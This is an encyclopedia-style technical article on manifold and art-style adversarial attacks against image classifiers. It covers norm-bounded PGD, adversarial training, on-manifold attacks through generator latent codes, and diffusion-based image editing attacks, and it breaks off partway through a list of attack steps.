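# Manifold and art-style adversarial attacks on image classifiers

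## Pixel distance, image manifolds and style

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier return the wrong label. Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change an image only by a small, fixed amount. Manifold and art-style attacks drop that limit. They may change an image a great deal, or build a new one, as long as people would still label it correctly.

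Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including networks trained on different pictures.

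Many later definitions also require the change to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as the result of a small change to a natural image. But Goodfellow, who coined the term, preferred in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) to define it by the attacker's purpose alone. One of his own adversarial examples was a phone snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material".

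### Norm balls

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, a 224 by 224 image is a list of 150,528 of them. A norm turns the difference between two such lists into a single distance. Two norms matter most here:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance: square every difference, add up the squares and take the square root.

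A norm ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A norm-bounded attack must keep its altered image inside that ball.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for using L-infinity on the grounds that a classifier should not react to differences the camera cannot record. Digital images often store each number in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255. Researchers now allow the attacker larger changes than this. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the customary limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

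Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises each number by ε where its weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, moves the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a 224 by 224 color image and an ε of 8/255, that is about 4,700m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though more complicated, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

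### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard norm-bounded attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the true label.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the direction of change that would increase the loss.
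3. Move every number by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, one round is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the true label and Π the projection. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative; hence the name.) On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues run ten rounds with steps of 2/255. The older fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε.

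Adversarial training uses the attack to make a better classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the search for weights that keep the loss low despite it. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained reached 46% against the strongest attack in their tests.

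A low loss in this problem guarantees robustness only to the changes in S. Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity ball as S and named fuller notions of visual similarity as an important direction for later research.

PGD needs the gradient, so the attacker must have the network itself. This is white-box access, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines as complete knowledge of a network's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the network's inputs and outputs. They can train a substitute network, run PGD on it, and hope that the results carry over to the target, as they did for Szegedy and colleagues.

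### Why pixel distance is a poor proxy for meaning

To test a classifier on new images, a researcher needs to know their true labels, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow presents the norm ball as a way to avoid this. If an attacked image is close enough to a labelled one, the tester can copy the label across. On this view, the change doesn't have to be imperceptible, and ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true label. The drawback is that the test leaves out every image far from a labelled one, even if its subject is obvious.

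A short calculation gives an idea of how much that excludes. Take a 224 by 224 colour image and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The largest possible L2 change comes from moving all 150,528 numbers by the full amount:

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

Now brighten the picture by adding 0.1 to every number, assuming that none is already so close to 1 that it hits the ceiling:

√150,528 × 0.1 ≈ 38.8

The brighter picture is more than three times as far from the original in L2 distance as any image in the ball. It exceeds the L-infinity limit by the same factor, since 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Yet it still shows the same dog, in slightly stronger light. The gap is even larger under the 4/255 limit customary for ImageNet, because images in that ball are at most about 6.1 from the original.

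Shifting an image sideways has a similar effect. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people would barely notice a one-pixel shift, although for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) slightly rotated and shifted two 32 by 32 images, a dog and a horse. Each result was at least 15.83 from its original in L2 distance, out of a possible 55.43. At that size, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to about 1.7.

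Pixel distance can also be small between images that people see as different. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 images, and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2 distance, while the same 4 and a noisy copy of itself were 4.8 apart. This happens because a little ink in the right place can turn one digit into another, while noise spread thinly over the whole image leaves the digit unchanged. L-infinity distance handled this case better, putting the noisy copy at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76. It does not solve the problem in general, since Sharif and colleagues found that people misread many images built to stay within commonly used limits. Raising the limit does not help either, because images at any given distance from an original include both near-copies and plainly different pictures.

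### The image manifold

A grid filled with random pixel values looks like television static. Pictures of letters, faces or dogs make up a tiny fraction of all possible grids. The manifold assumption is that pictures of any one kind lie on a low-dimensional set, called the image manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. "Low-dimensional" means that a few numbers are enough to specify a picture's position on the manifold.

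For example, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset of 28 by 28 images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Each image has 784 pixels, all determined by the letter, the font and a few transformation settings. The manifold is the set of images these choices can produce, so it includes a slightly tilted A but not an A with grey dots scattered over the background.

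Nobody has such a list of settings for photographs, so researchers approximate the manifold with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The latent code is like the slider positions a video game player sets for a character's jaw, nose and hair, and the generator is like the program that draws the face from them. Unlike the sliders, the numbers in a latent code have no names, and training determines what each one does. Some generators also take a class label, so that a user can ask for a 5 or a shoe. An encoder works in reverse, finding a latent code for an existing image.

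Moving along the manifold can change what a picture shows. A handwritten 5 can gradually become a 6, and a classifier that then labels it "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image on the manifold that the classifier gets wrong even though the original class is still the most probable one for that image under the true data distribution. Their experiments suggest that ordinary norm-bounded attacks leave the manifold. The true distribution of real photographs is unknown, so an attacker has to rely on a generator's approximation of it, and a poor generator can produce pictures that are off the manifold or in the wrong class.

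### Content and style

An image's content is what it shows and how it is laid out, while its style is its texture, colour and contrast. A phone filter that turns a harbour photograph into a watercolour changes the style but keeps the content, since the boats and the jetty stay where they were. Brightening a photograph is one of the simplest changes of style.

Researchers often summarise style with statistics of a network's activations, the values its layers compute from an image. One set of activations might detect fine vertical stripes, with a value for each location in the image. The average and spread of those values show how much striping the image has, but not where it is. Such statistics therefore capture texture and colour better than layout.

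The split between style and subject is convenient but imprecise. A zebra's stripes are texture, but they are also much of what distinguishes it from a horse, so an attack that changes only "style" can still alter features that identify the subject.

### Attacks without a norm limit

An unrestricted adversarial example is a misclassified image that people still label correctly, with no limit on its pixel distance from any original. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines an image x as an unrestricted adversarial example if people can label it and o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label people give it and f(x) is the classifier's label. Norm-bounded adversarial examples are a special case. To illustrate the difference, the paper compares an attacker who puts stickers on an existing stop sign with one who manufactures a new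 sign, perhaps in a different font or size, that drivers would still recognise.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues framed the problem as a contest with prizes. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get the full code and weights and may submit any image. They win if a panel of at least three human judges is unanimously certain of the answer and the classifier confidently gives the other one. A classifier that always abstained would never lose, so the rules also require 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures. By April 2020, according to a copy of the contest's notes on Ecosyste.ms, Chongli Qin and colleagues had claimed to solve a warm-up round against fixed attacks, and the organisers were still preparing the unrestricted round.

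The rules required judges to reject paintings, drawings, toys and other depictions, though they could accept photorealistic renderings. A bird repainted in watercolour would have been inadmissible, even if it was plainly a bird. Song and colleagues' definition has no such exclusion, and most art-style attacks qualify only under that looser definition.

Gilmer and colleagues argue on practical grounds for giving attackers this much freedom. They looked for real systems in which an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and viewers will not mind as long as they can follow the fight. Goodfellow agrees that the norm ball is a poor model of real attacks, but defends it as a tool for basic research because it is clearly defined and even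 this restricted problem is extremely hard for defenders to solve.

An attacker who drops the norm limit has to show in some other way that the true label still applies. Within a small norm ball, the label is assumed to stay the same. Without that limit, an attacker could replace a bird with a bicycle and count the answer "bicycle" as an error. Brown and colleagues require judges to agree unanimously on the label. Song and colleagues use a generator trained to produce images of a requested class, then ask people whether the images belong to that class.

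Manifold attacks search for plausible images that a classifier gets wrong, usually by adjusting a generator's latent code. Art-style attacks change an image's texture, colour or painterly look until the classifier errs, and are designed to keep the subject recognisable.

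## Searching for errors along the data manifold

By 2018 many researchers believed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. On this view, a network does well on the kind of image it saw in training, and an attack works by changing an image into a kind that the training data didn't cover. Some defences based on this belief use a generator to replace a suspicious image with the nearest plausible one, then classify the replacement. Replacing the image can't help if the classifier also makes mistakes on plausible images.

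Two studies from that year searched for such mistakes only on the manifold. One used an artificial problem whose manifold can be defined in one line. The other used images of letters, handwritten digits, clothing and faces.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced images with points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere each point lies on.

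A point's length settles its true label. A point can slide any distance along the inner sphere and still belong to the inner class, so there is no need for a norm ball or a panel of judges. Gilmer and colleagues' search, which they named the manifold attack, takes advantage of this:

1. Start from a random point x on one of the spheres.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and take a step of size 0.01 that increases it.
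3. Rescale the new point to the length of the original, which puts it back on the sphere.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times. To find a nearby error, stop at the first one. To find the worst error, keep going.

The attack maximises the loss L(θ, x̂, y) subject to ‖x̂‖₂ = ‖x‖₂. It is PGD constrained to the sphere instead of the norm ball.

The main target was a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on 50 million points. Gilmer and colleagues saw no errors when they tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, but the manifold attack did find errors. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. The outer sphere is 0.3 away, so a typical point was closer to a misclassified point on its own sphere than to any point on the outer one. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25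 apart. The true distance to an error may be smaller than 0.18, because PGD doesn't always find the nearest one.

Two-dimensional slices through the space help explain how 20 million tests could miss these errors. In a random slice, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the classes, but in a slice chosen to pass through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the whole outer circle as inner. Such slices make up a tiny share of the space, so random sampling almost never lands in one.

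The effect depended on dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network in 90 dimensions or fewer, the attack found no errors. The errors were about 0.7 away in 100 dimensions and 0.18 away in 500.

### How a network can be accurate for the wrong reasons

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network simple enough to analyse exactly. After a rotation of the axes, it puts a point z in the inner class if

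α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

The boundary is an ellipsoid, with one coefficient αᵢ for each axis. The network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If a coefficient is above 1, the network misclassifies the inner sphere's points on that axis as outer, and if it is below 0.59, the network misclassifies the outer sphere's points on that axis as inner.

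With 50 million training points, the network learned a perfect set of coefficients. With only a million, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. (The paper gives the number as 325 out of 500 in its text and 394 in a figure caption.)

Random sampling rarely finds the errors because the coefficients average out. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 axes, so each zᵢ² is around 1/500 and the sum is close to the average coefficient. Coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. Only a point with much of its length along a few axes with wrong coefficients is misclassified. Such points are very rare in a random sample, but an attacker can find one directly by following the gradient.

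More training could improve the network's average performance while making its worst case worse. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect set of coefficients and kept training, its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

### A bound on the distance to the nearest error

These results might seem to reflect a flaw in particular networks. Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the spheres the problem is more general. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of E. Then for any classifier with an accuracy of at least 50% but below 100%,

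d(E) ≤ O( Φ⁻¹(p) / √n )

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the curve below it. The O( ) allows for a constant factor, which is close to 1 in the paper's simulations.

The proof asks how a classifier could keep its errors as far as possible from everything else.

1. The best arrangement is to gather all the errors into one round cap at a pole of the sphere. This is an older theorem of Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.
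2. In high dimensions, any single coordinate of a random point on the sphere approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 500 that is about 0.045, so nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one picks.
3. A cap that contains a share 1 − p of the surface must therefore start at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n above the equator.
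4. A typical point is near the equator, so its distance from the cap is about the same as that height.

For a classifier with a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, which gives a distance of about 0.10. A cap covering 1% of the sphere's surface therefore starts about 10% of the way from the centre to the pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts 98% of the way to the pole, far from most of the globe.

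The bound rises very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate | Φ⁻¹(p) | Largest average distance in 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 |

To double the distance from its value at a 1% error rate, a classifier would have to make about 6,000 times fewer errors. The network with no observed errors is consistent with this, since its average distance of 0.18 is a little below the limit for one error in 10 million.

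Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, using anywhere from 1,000 training points to an unlimited supply. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the bound, meaning that the networks' errors were about as far away as their error rate allowed. On this problem, a network can therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

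The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that the rule "inner if the length is at most 1.15" makes no errors on the spheres and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. They also give a method for turning an accurate classifier into a robust one. Its guarantee may be weak when the original classifier's error rate is as small as the one Gilmer and colleagues observed, and they leave that case open. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, link nearby data points into a graph and derive features from its overall shape, which barely changes when each point moves a little. They prove that this works in an artificial setting where neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers fail.

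### Whether the bound applies to images

The proof relies on the sphere being equally wide in every direction, but image data are wider in some directions than in others. In MNIST, about 100 directions account for most of the variation among the images.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by constructing an artificial set of errors. They took the direction in which MNIST images vary most and counted every image beyond a cut-off along it as an error, choosing the cut-off to give a 1% error rate. The average L2 distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it was an estimated 5.0, even though that network's error rate was higher, at 1.4%. On MNIST, a classifier can therefore become much more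 robust without becoming more accurate, which the theorem rules out on the spheres.

Later measurements extended this conclusion to colour photographs. The sphere's bound relies on concentration of measure, which means that slightly expanding any modest-sized set makes it cover almost everything. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses this property to derive limits for any classifier, first on a sphere and then for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Whether those limits matter in practice depends on how concentrated real images are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates this from samples and concludes that concentration is not the sole reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, generalised the flat-cut test from MNIST to other norms.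 For CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255, they found that concentration alone would allow an imperfect classifier a robust accuracy above 93%, compared with the 46% achieved by Mądry and colleagues' network. The best earlier estimate of what concentration would allow was about 82%.

Prescott and colleagues did not build a classifier that reaches 93%, and the true ceiling could be lower for reasons other than concentration. Their method ignores labels, so it looks for any set of images that could serve as errors, whether or not a sensible classifier would get them wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the limits on robustness cannot be understood without labels. Still, the sphere theorem gives little reason to think that robust image classifiers are impossible. It also doesn't settle whether image classifiers have errors on the image manifold,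 and finding out requires searching among images.

### Searching among letters, clothes and faces

On the spheres, a point's length fixes its label, but images have no such rule. That is why the definition of an on-manifold adversarial example from Stutz and colleagues requires the original class to remain the most probable one. In symbols, for an original image x with label y, the changed image x̃ must satisfy

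f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

where f is the classifier and p is the true data distribution.

Their attack works on the latent code. An encoder converts the image into a code z, and the attack looks for a change ζ to that code:

max over ζ of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

Here dec is the decoder, the part of the generator that turns a code into an image. The gradient runs back from the loss through the classifier and the decoder to the code. Stutz and colleagues took 40 steps and let each number in the code move by at most 0.3. This is still a norm limit, but it applies to the code. A small change in the code can alter many pixels at once, for instance by making a pen stroke thicker.

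The manifold is known exactly in FONTS, an artificial dataset of transformed letters made by Stutz and colleagues. Six numbers control each transformation, and the drawing procedure serves as the decoder. The dataset contains 112 versions of each letter in each font, or 1.12 million images in all.

The other three datasets have no known manifold:

- EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, from which they used handwritten digits.
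- Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities, shrunk to 56 by 48 pixels and sorted into male and female.

Stutz and colleagues trained a VAE-GAN, an image generator with two parts. One part learned to compress each image into a code of ten numbers and reconstruct the image from it, while keeping the distribution of codes close to a standard bell curve. The other part, a second network, learned to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushed the generator towards sharper images.

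Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, so the true label should survive any change to the code. A single generator for all classes lacks this safeguard, and when they tried one, some attacks changed the true class even though they had reduced the limit on how much each number in the code could change from 0.3 to 0.1.

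The attacks found on-manifold errors in all four datasets, but these were harder to find than the off-manifold errors that ordinary attacks found. Many of the changes were easy to describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Ordinary attacks on the same images produced changes that looked like random noise.

### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

To find out where norm-bounded attacks end up, Stutz and colleagues measured how far the attacked images were from the manifold. For an attacked letter in FONTS, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched the six settings for the closest image that the drawing procedure could produce. It was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the same as the distance the attack had moved the image:

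‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂ ≈ ‖x̃ − x‖₂

where π(x̃) is the closest image on the manifold. By Pythagoras, this means that the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. If it had also moved some way along it, the closest point would have been somewhere other than the start. On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image with a flat surface through the image's 50 nearest neighbours, and the result was similar.

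They attribute the right angle to training, which makes the loss low all along the manifold. Moving along the manifold therefore changes the loss very little, so the direction in which the loss rises fastest must point away from the manifold.

The right angle is weaker evidence for this explanation than it might seem, because a completely random change would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. A FONTS image has 784 pixels and the manifold has six directions, so on average less than 1% of a random change's squared length would lie along the manifold. The test shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they leave because the loss is flat there.

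Comparing attacks at equal pixel distance is more informative, and one such comparison suggests the opposite, that changes resembling natural variation do more harm. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, identified the directions in which CIFAR-10 images of each class vary most and least, then ran L2 attacks of the same size within each group. Attacks along the 500 directions of greatest variation cut a normally trained network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 directions of least variation. However, a flat 500-dimensional space is a crude stand-in for the manifold, since it also contains many blurry mixtures that no camera would produce.

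Xiao and colleagues also attacked normally trained networks through a generator's latent code. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 3.41%, compared with 5.39% under ordinary PGD. PGD reduced accuracy further than the latent attack on MNIST (3.92% versus 10.74%) and ImageNet (0.00% versus 0.26%). These rankings don't mean much, because a limit on pixel changes and a limit on latent changes are in different units. The results do confirm that attacks through a generator can find many errors, even on photographs.

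The clearest support for the off-manifold view comes from a dataset in which the manifold and the labels are both known exactly. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated 60 by 60 pixel drawings of curves and trained a network to say whether each curve crosses itself. A program can compute the true label for any latent code, so they could check it after every attack. After training on 66 million drawings, the network was 98.75% accurate. A pixel attack with an L2 limit of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The most effective attack on the latent code reduced it only to 94.8%.

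Kindermans and Staats then retrained the network on drawings with random noise added to the pixels, which in effect thickens the manifold enough to include the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, as would be expected if the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on anything off the manifold. The remedy worked less well at a higher resolution of 120 by 120 pixels, where accuracy was 88.52% under an attack twice as large, which kept the change per pixel the same.

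An attacker has a great deal of space to use off the manifold. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to any one class extend through nearly all of image space, so every image is close to one that the network misclassifies.

### Is robustness on the manifold just accuracy?

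A classifier generalises well if it is accurate on new examples from the same source as its training data. Stutz and colleagues claim that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". They reason that an on-manifold adversarial example is an image the source could have produced, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error of the kind a test set is meant to catch.

They tested the claim by training the same network design on 250 to 40,000 images, five times at each size. More training images lowered both the test error and the on-manifold attack's success rate on correctly classified images. The link between the two was strong on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except against networks trained to resist them. Other network designs and L2 attacks gave the same pattern. Attacks transferred from another network showed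 it more weakly, because few of them succeeded.

The claim is partly true by definition, because a classifier with no errors on the manifold has no on-manifold adversarial examples. But test error measures the share of the manifold that errors cover, while attack success measures the share of points that have an error close enough for the attack to reach. The sphere network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet most points had a mistake about 0.18 away, so its test error was a very misleading measure of its on-manifold robustness.

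Dimension probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. On a sphere in ten dimensions, errors covering 1% of the surface can be roughly 0.7 away from a typical point, compared with 0.10 in 500 dimensions. A point on the 500-dimensional sphere can move in 499 directions, whereas with only a few directions, a small patch of errors can be out of reach of most points. The attacks by Stutz and colleagues adjusted only six or ten numbers, so the number of errors and the number of points near an error could be expected to fall together.

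It is unclear which case better describes photographs. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in each CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions, which would favour Stutz and colleagues' claim. However, this estimation method tends to underestimate the number of dimensions when there are few samples.

For the curve drawings, it also matters whether the errors are blatant. Kindermans and Staats measured how far each drawing was from the true boundary between the classes, where a curve is just about to touch itself. About 6% of all drawings were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of those the network got wrong without any attack. The errors found by the latent attack were also closer to the boundary than typical drawings, though not as close as the mistakes the network made without an attack. Many looked ambiguous to people too, and Kindermans and Staats call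 such errors excusable.

They criticise both founding studies for treating the classes as separate manifolds that never meet, when real classes often do. A hurried 7, for example, can be indistinguishable from a 1. Neither study had a true class boundary in the latent space, so neither could tell a difficult case from an obvious mistake. On the spheres, every error is an obvious mistake because the classes are 0.3 apart everywhere. In FONTS or EMNIST, some successful attacks may have produced letters or digits that people would also hesitate over.

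Low test error is reasonable evidence of on-manifold robustness when the manifold has few dimensions and most errors are borderline cases. Otherwise, an attack can find errors that the test set misses.

### Training on on-manifold examples

If on-manifold errors are ordinary errors, then training on them should make a classifier more accurate. Stutz and colleagues changed adversarial training so that its inner search runs over the latent code:

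min over w of Σₙ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L( f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ )

Here w stands for the classifier's weights and zₙ for the code of the n-th training image. This lowered the test error considerably on FONTS with the true manifold, especially when there were few training images. Replacing the true manifold with a learned one preserved the benefit. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA.

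Much of that decline came from the quality of the generators. Some generated letters were misshapen, and most of the attacked faces were not very realistic. A classifier that mislabels such a picture hasn't necessarily made an error on the manifold, and training on it helps little with real images. Stutz and colleagues therefore replaced the generator with adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of each training image. This restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it worked better than random transformations of the same kinds.

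Training with the single generator for all classes made classifiers slightly less accurate than normal training did, because some generated images had changed class but kept their original label.

Unlike on-manifold training, ordinary adversarial training protected against ordinary norm-bounded attacks, but on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute the need for more images to the noise patterns that the network has to learn in addition to the actual task. Classifiers trained with both methods fell between the two, with higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training gave but less robustness to ordinary attacks.

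The benefit to accuracy has been inconsistent on harder datasets. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on latent-code attacks, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet, but fell from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on MNIST. The drop on CIFAR-10 could be due to a worse generator or to the size of the latent changes, which was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, although the same number can mean a large change in one generator and a small one in another.

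## Attacks made with GANs and diffusion models

The latent-code attack that Stutz and colleagues used on letters and digits can also work on photographs, but only if the generator can produce convincing ones. Their generator did poorly on faces, but better generators have since made this much less of a problem.

Attackers use GANs and diffusion models either to synthesize new images or to edit real photographs. In synthesis, the attacker starts from a random latent code and a requested class, such as "goldfish", and adjusts the generation process until the classifier mislabels the image. There is no original photograph to supply a label, so the attacker assumes that the generator drew the requested class. In editing, the attacker encodes a photograph, alters the code and decodes the result, assuming that the edit hasn't changed the subject and the photograph's label still applies. In both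 cases, the success rate counts how often the classifier disagrees with the assumed label, so it overstates the number of real errors when those labels are wrong.

### Early attacks with GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. Song and colleagues noted that a perfect class-conditional generator g would let an attacker list every unrestricted adversarial example for a classifier f by finding all the codes z and classes y for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. They approximated g with an AC-GAN, whose auxiliary classifier helps make each image match the requested class.

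Their attack searches for a code that minimises a sum of three terms. *AT-GAN* (2019), a later GAN attack, gives the sum as

(λ₁/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log C(y | g(z, y)) − max over y′ ≠ y of log f(y′ | g(z, y))

The first term keeps the m numbers in the code close to those of a random starting code z⁰. The second rewards pictures that an extra classifier C still assigns to the requested class y. The third rewards pictures that the target classifier f mislabels with high confidence. Song and colleagues needed people to check the labels because C is also a neural network and can confidently label a picture that people can't recognize.

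They also tried adding a small amount of trainable noise to the generator's output. This widens the range of images the attack can produce, but some of them may be images the generator could not produce on its own.

Two methods from 2019 gave the attacker more specific controls. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi and colleagues used generators with adjustable face attributes and searched for settings that made a classifier err. Poursaeed and colleagues used StyleGAN, a generator with separate inputs for style and noise. The style variables control broad properties such as pose and colouring, and the noise variables control fine detail such as the placement of hairs, so an attacker can change one set without changing the other.

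GANs are unreliable for such attacks because disturbing the generation process often degrades the image. *AdvDiff* (2023) reports that its diffusion-based attack far outperformed GAN-based ones in success rate and image quality, especially on ImageNet.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it receives a mixture of an image and random noise,

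zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where z₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step number t rises. The model learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually with a text prompt to steer it. At any point, subtracting all the predicted noise at once gives a rough preview of the finished picture:

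ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)) / √ᾱₜ

Here ε_θ is the model's prediction and c is the prompt. The preview is useful to an attacker because ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so their predictions on the unfinished picture would be unreliable.

Most of the attacks below use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Its autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the model denoises that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. For these attacks, the latent code is this grid, with or without noise.

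### Editing a photograph, step by step

Two attacks from 2023 set the pattern for editing. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced DiffAttack, and *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced a method known as ACA. Both follow roughly these steps:

1. Encode the photograph into a clean latent z₀.
2. Run the denoising process backwards to find the noisy latent from which the model would have produced this photograph. This is possible with a denoising rule called DDIM, which adds no fresh randomness.
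3. Correct the round trip. Inversion is inexact, so the attacker adjusts the numbers that represent an empty prompt until denoising gives back the original photograph.
4. Denoise the latent, decode it and show the picture to a classifier.
5. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss and move the latent in a direction that increases the loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, then decode the final latent.

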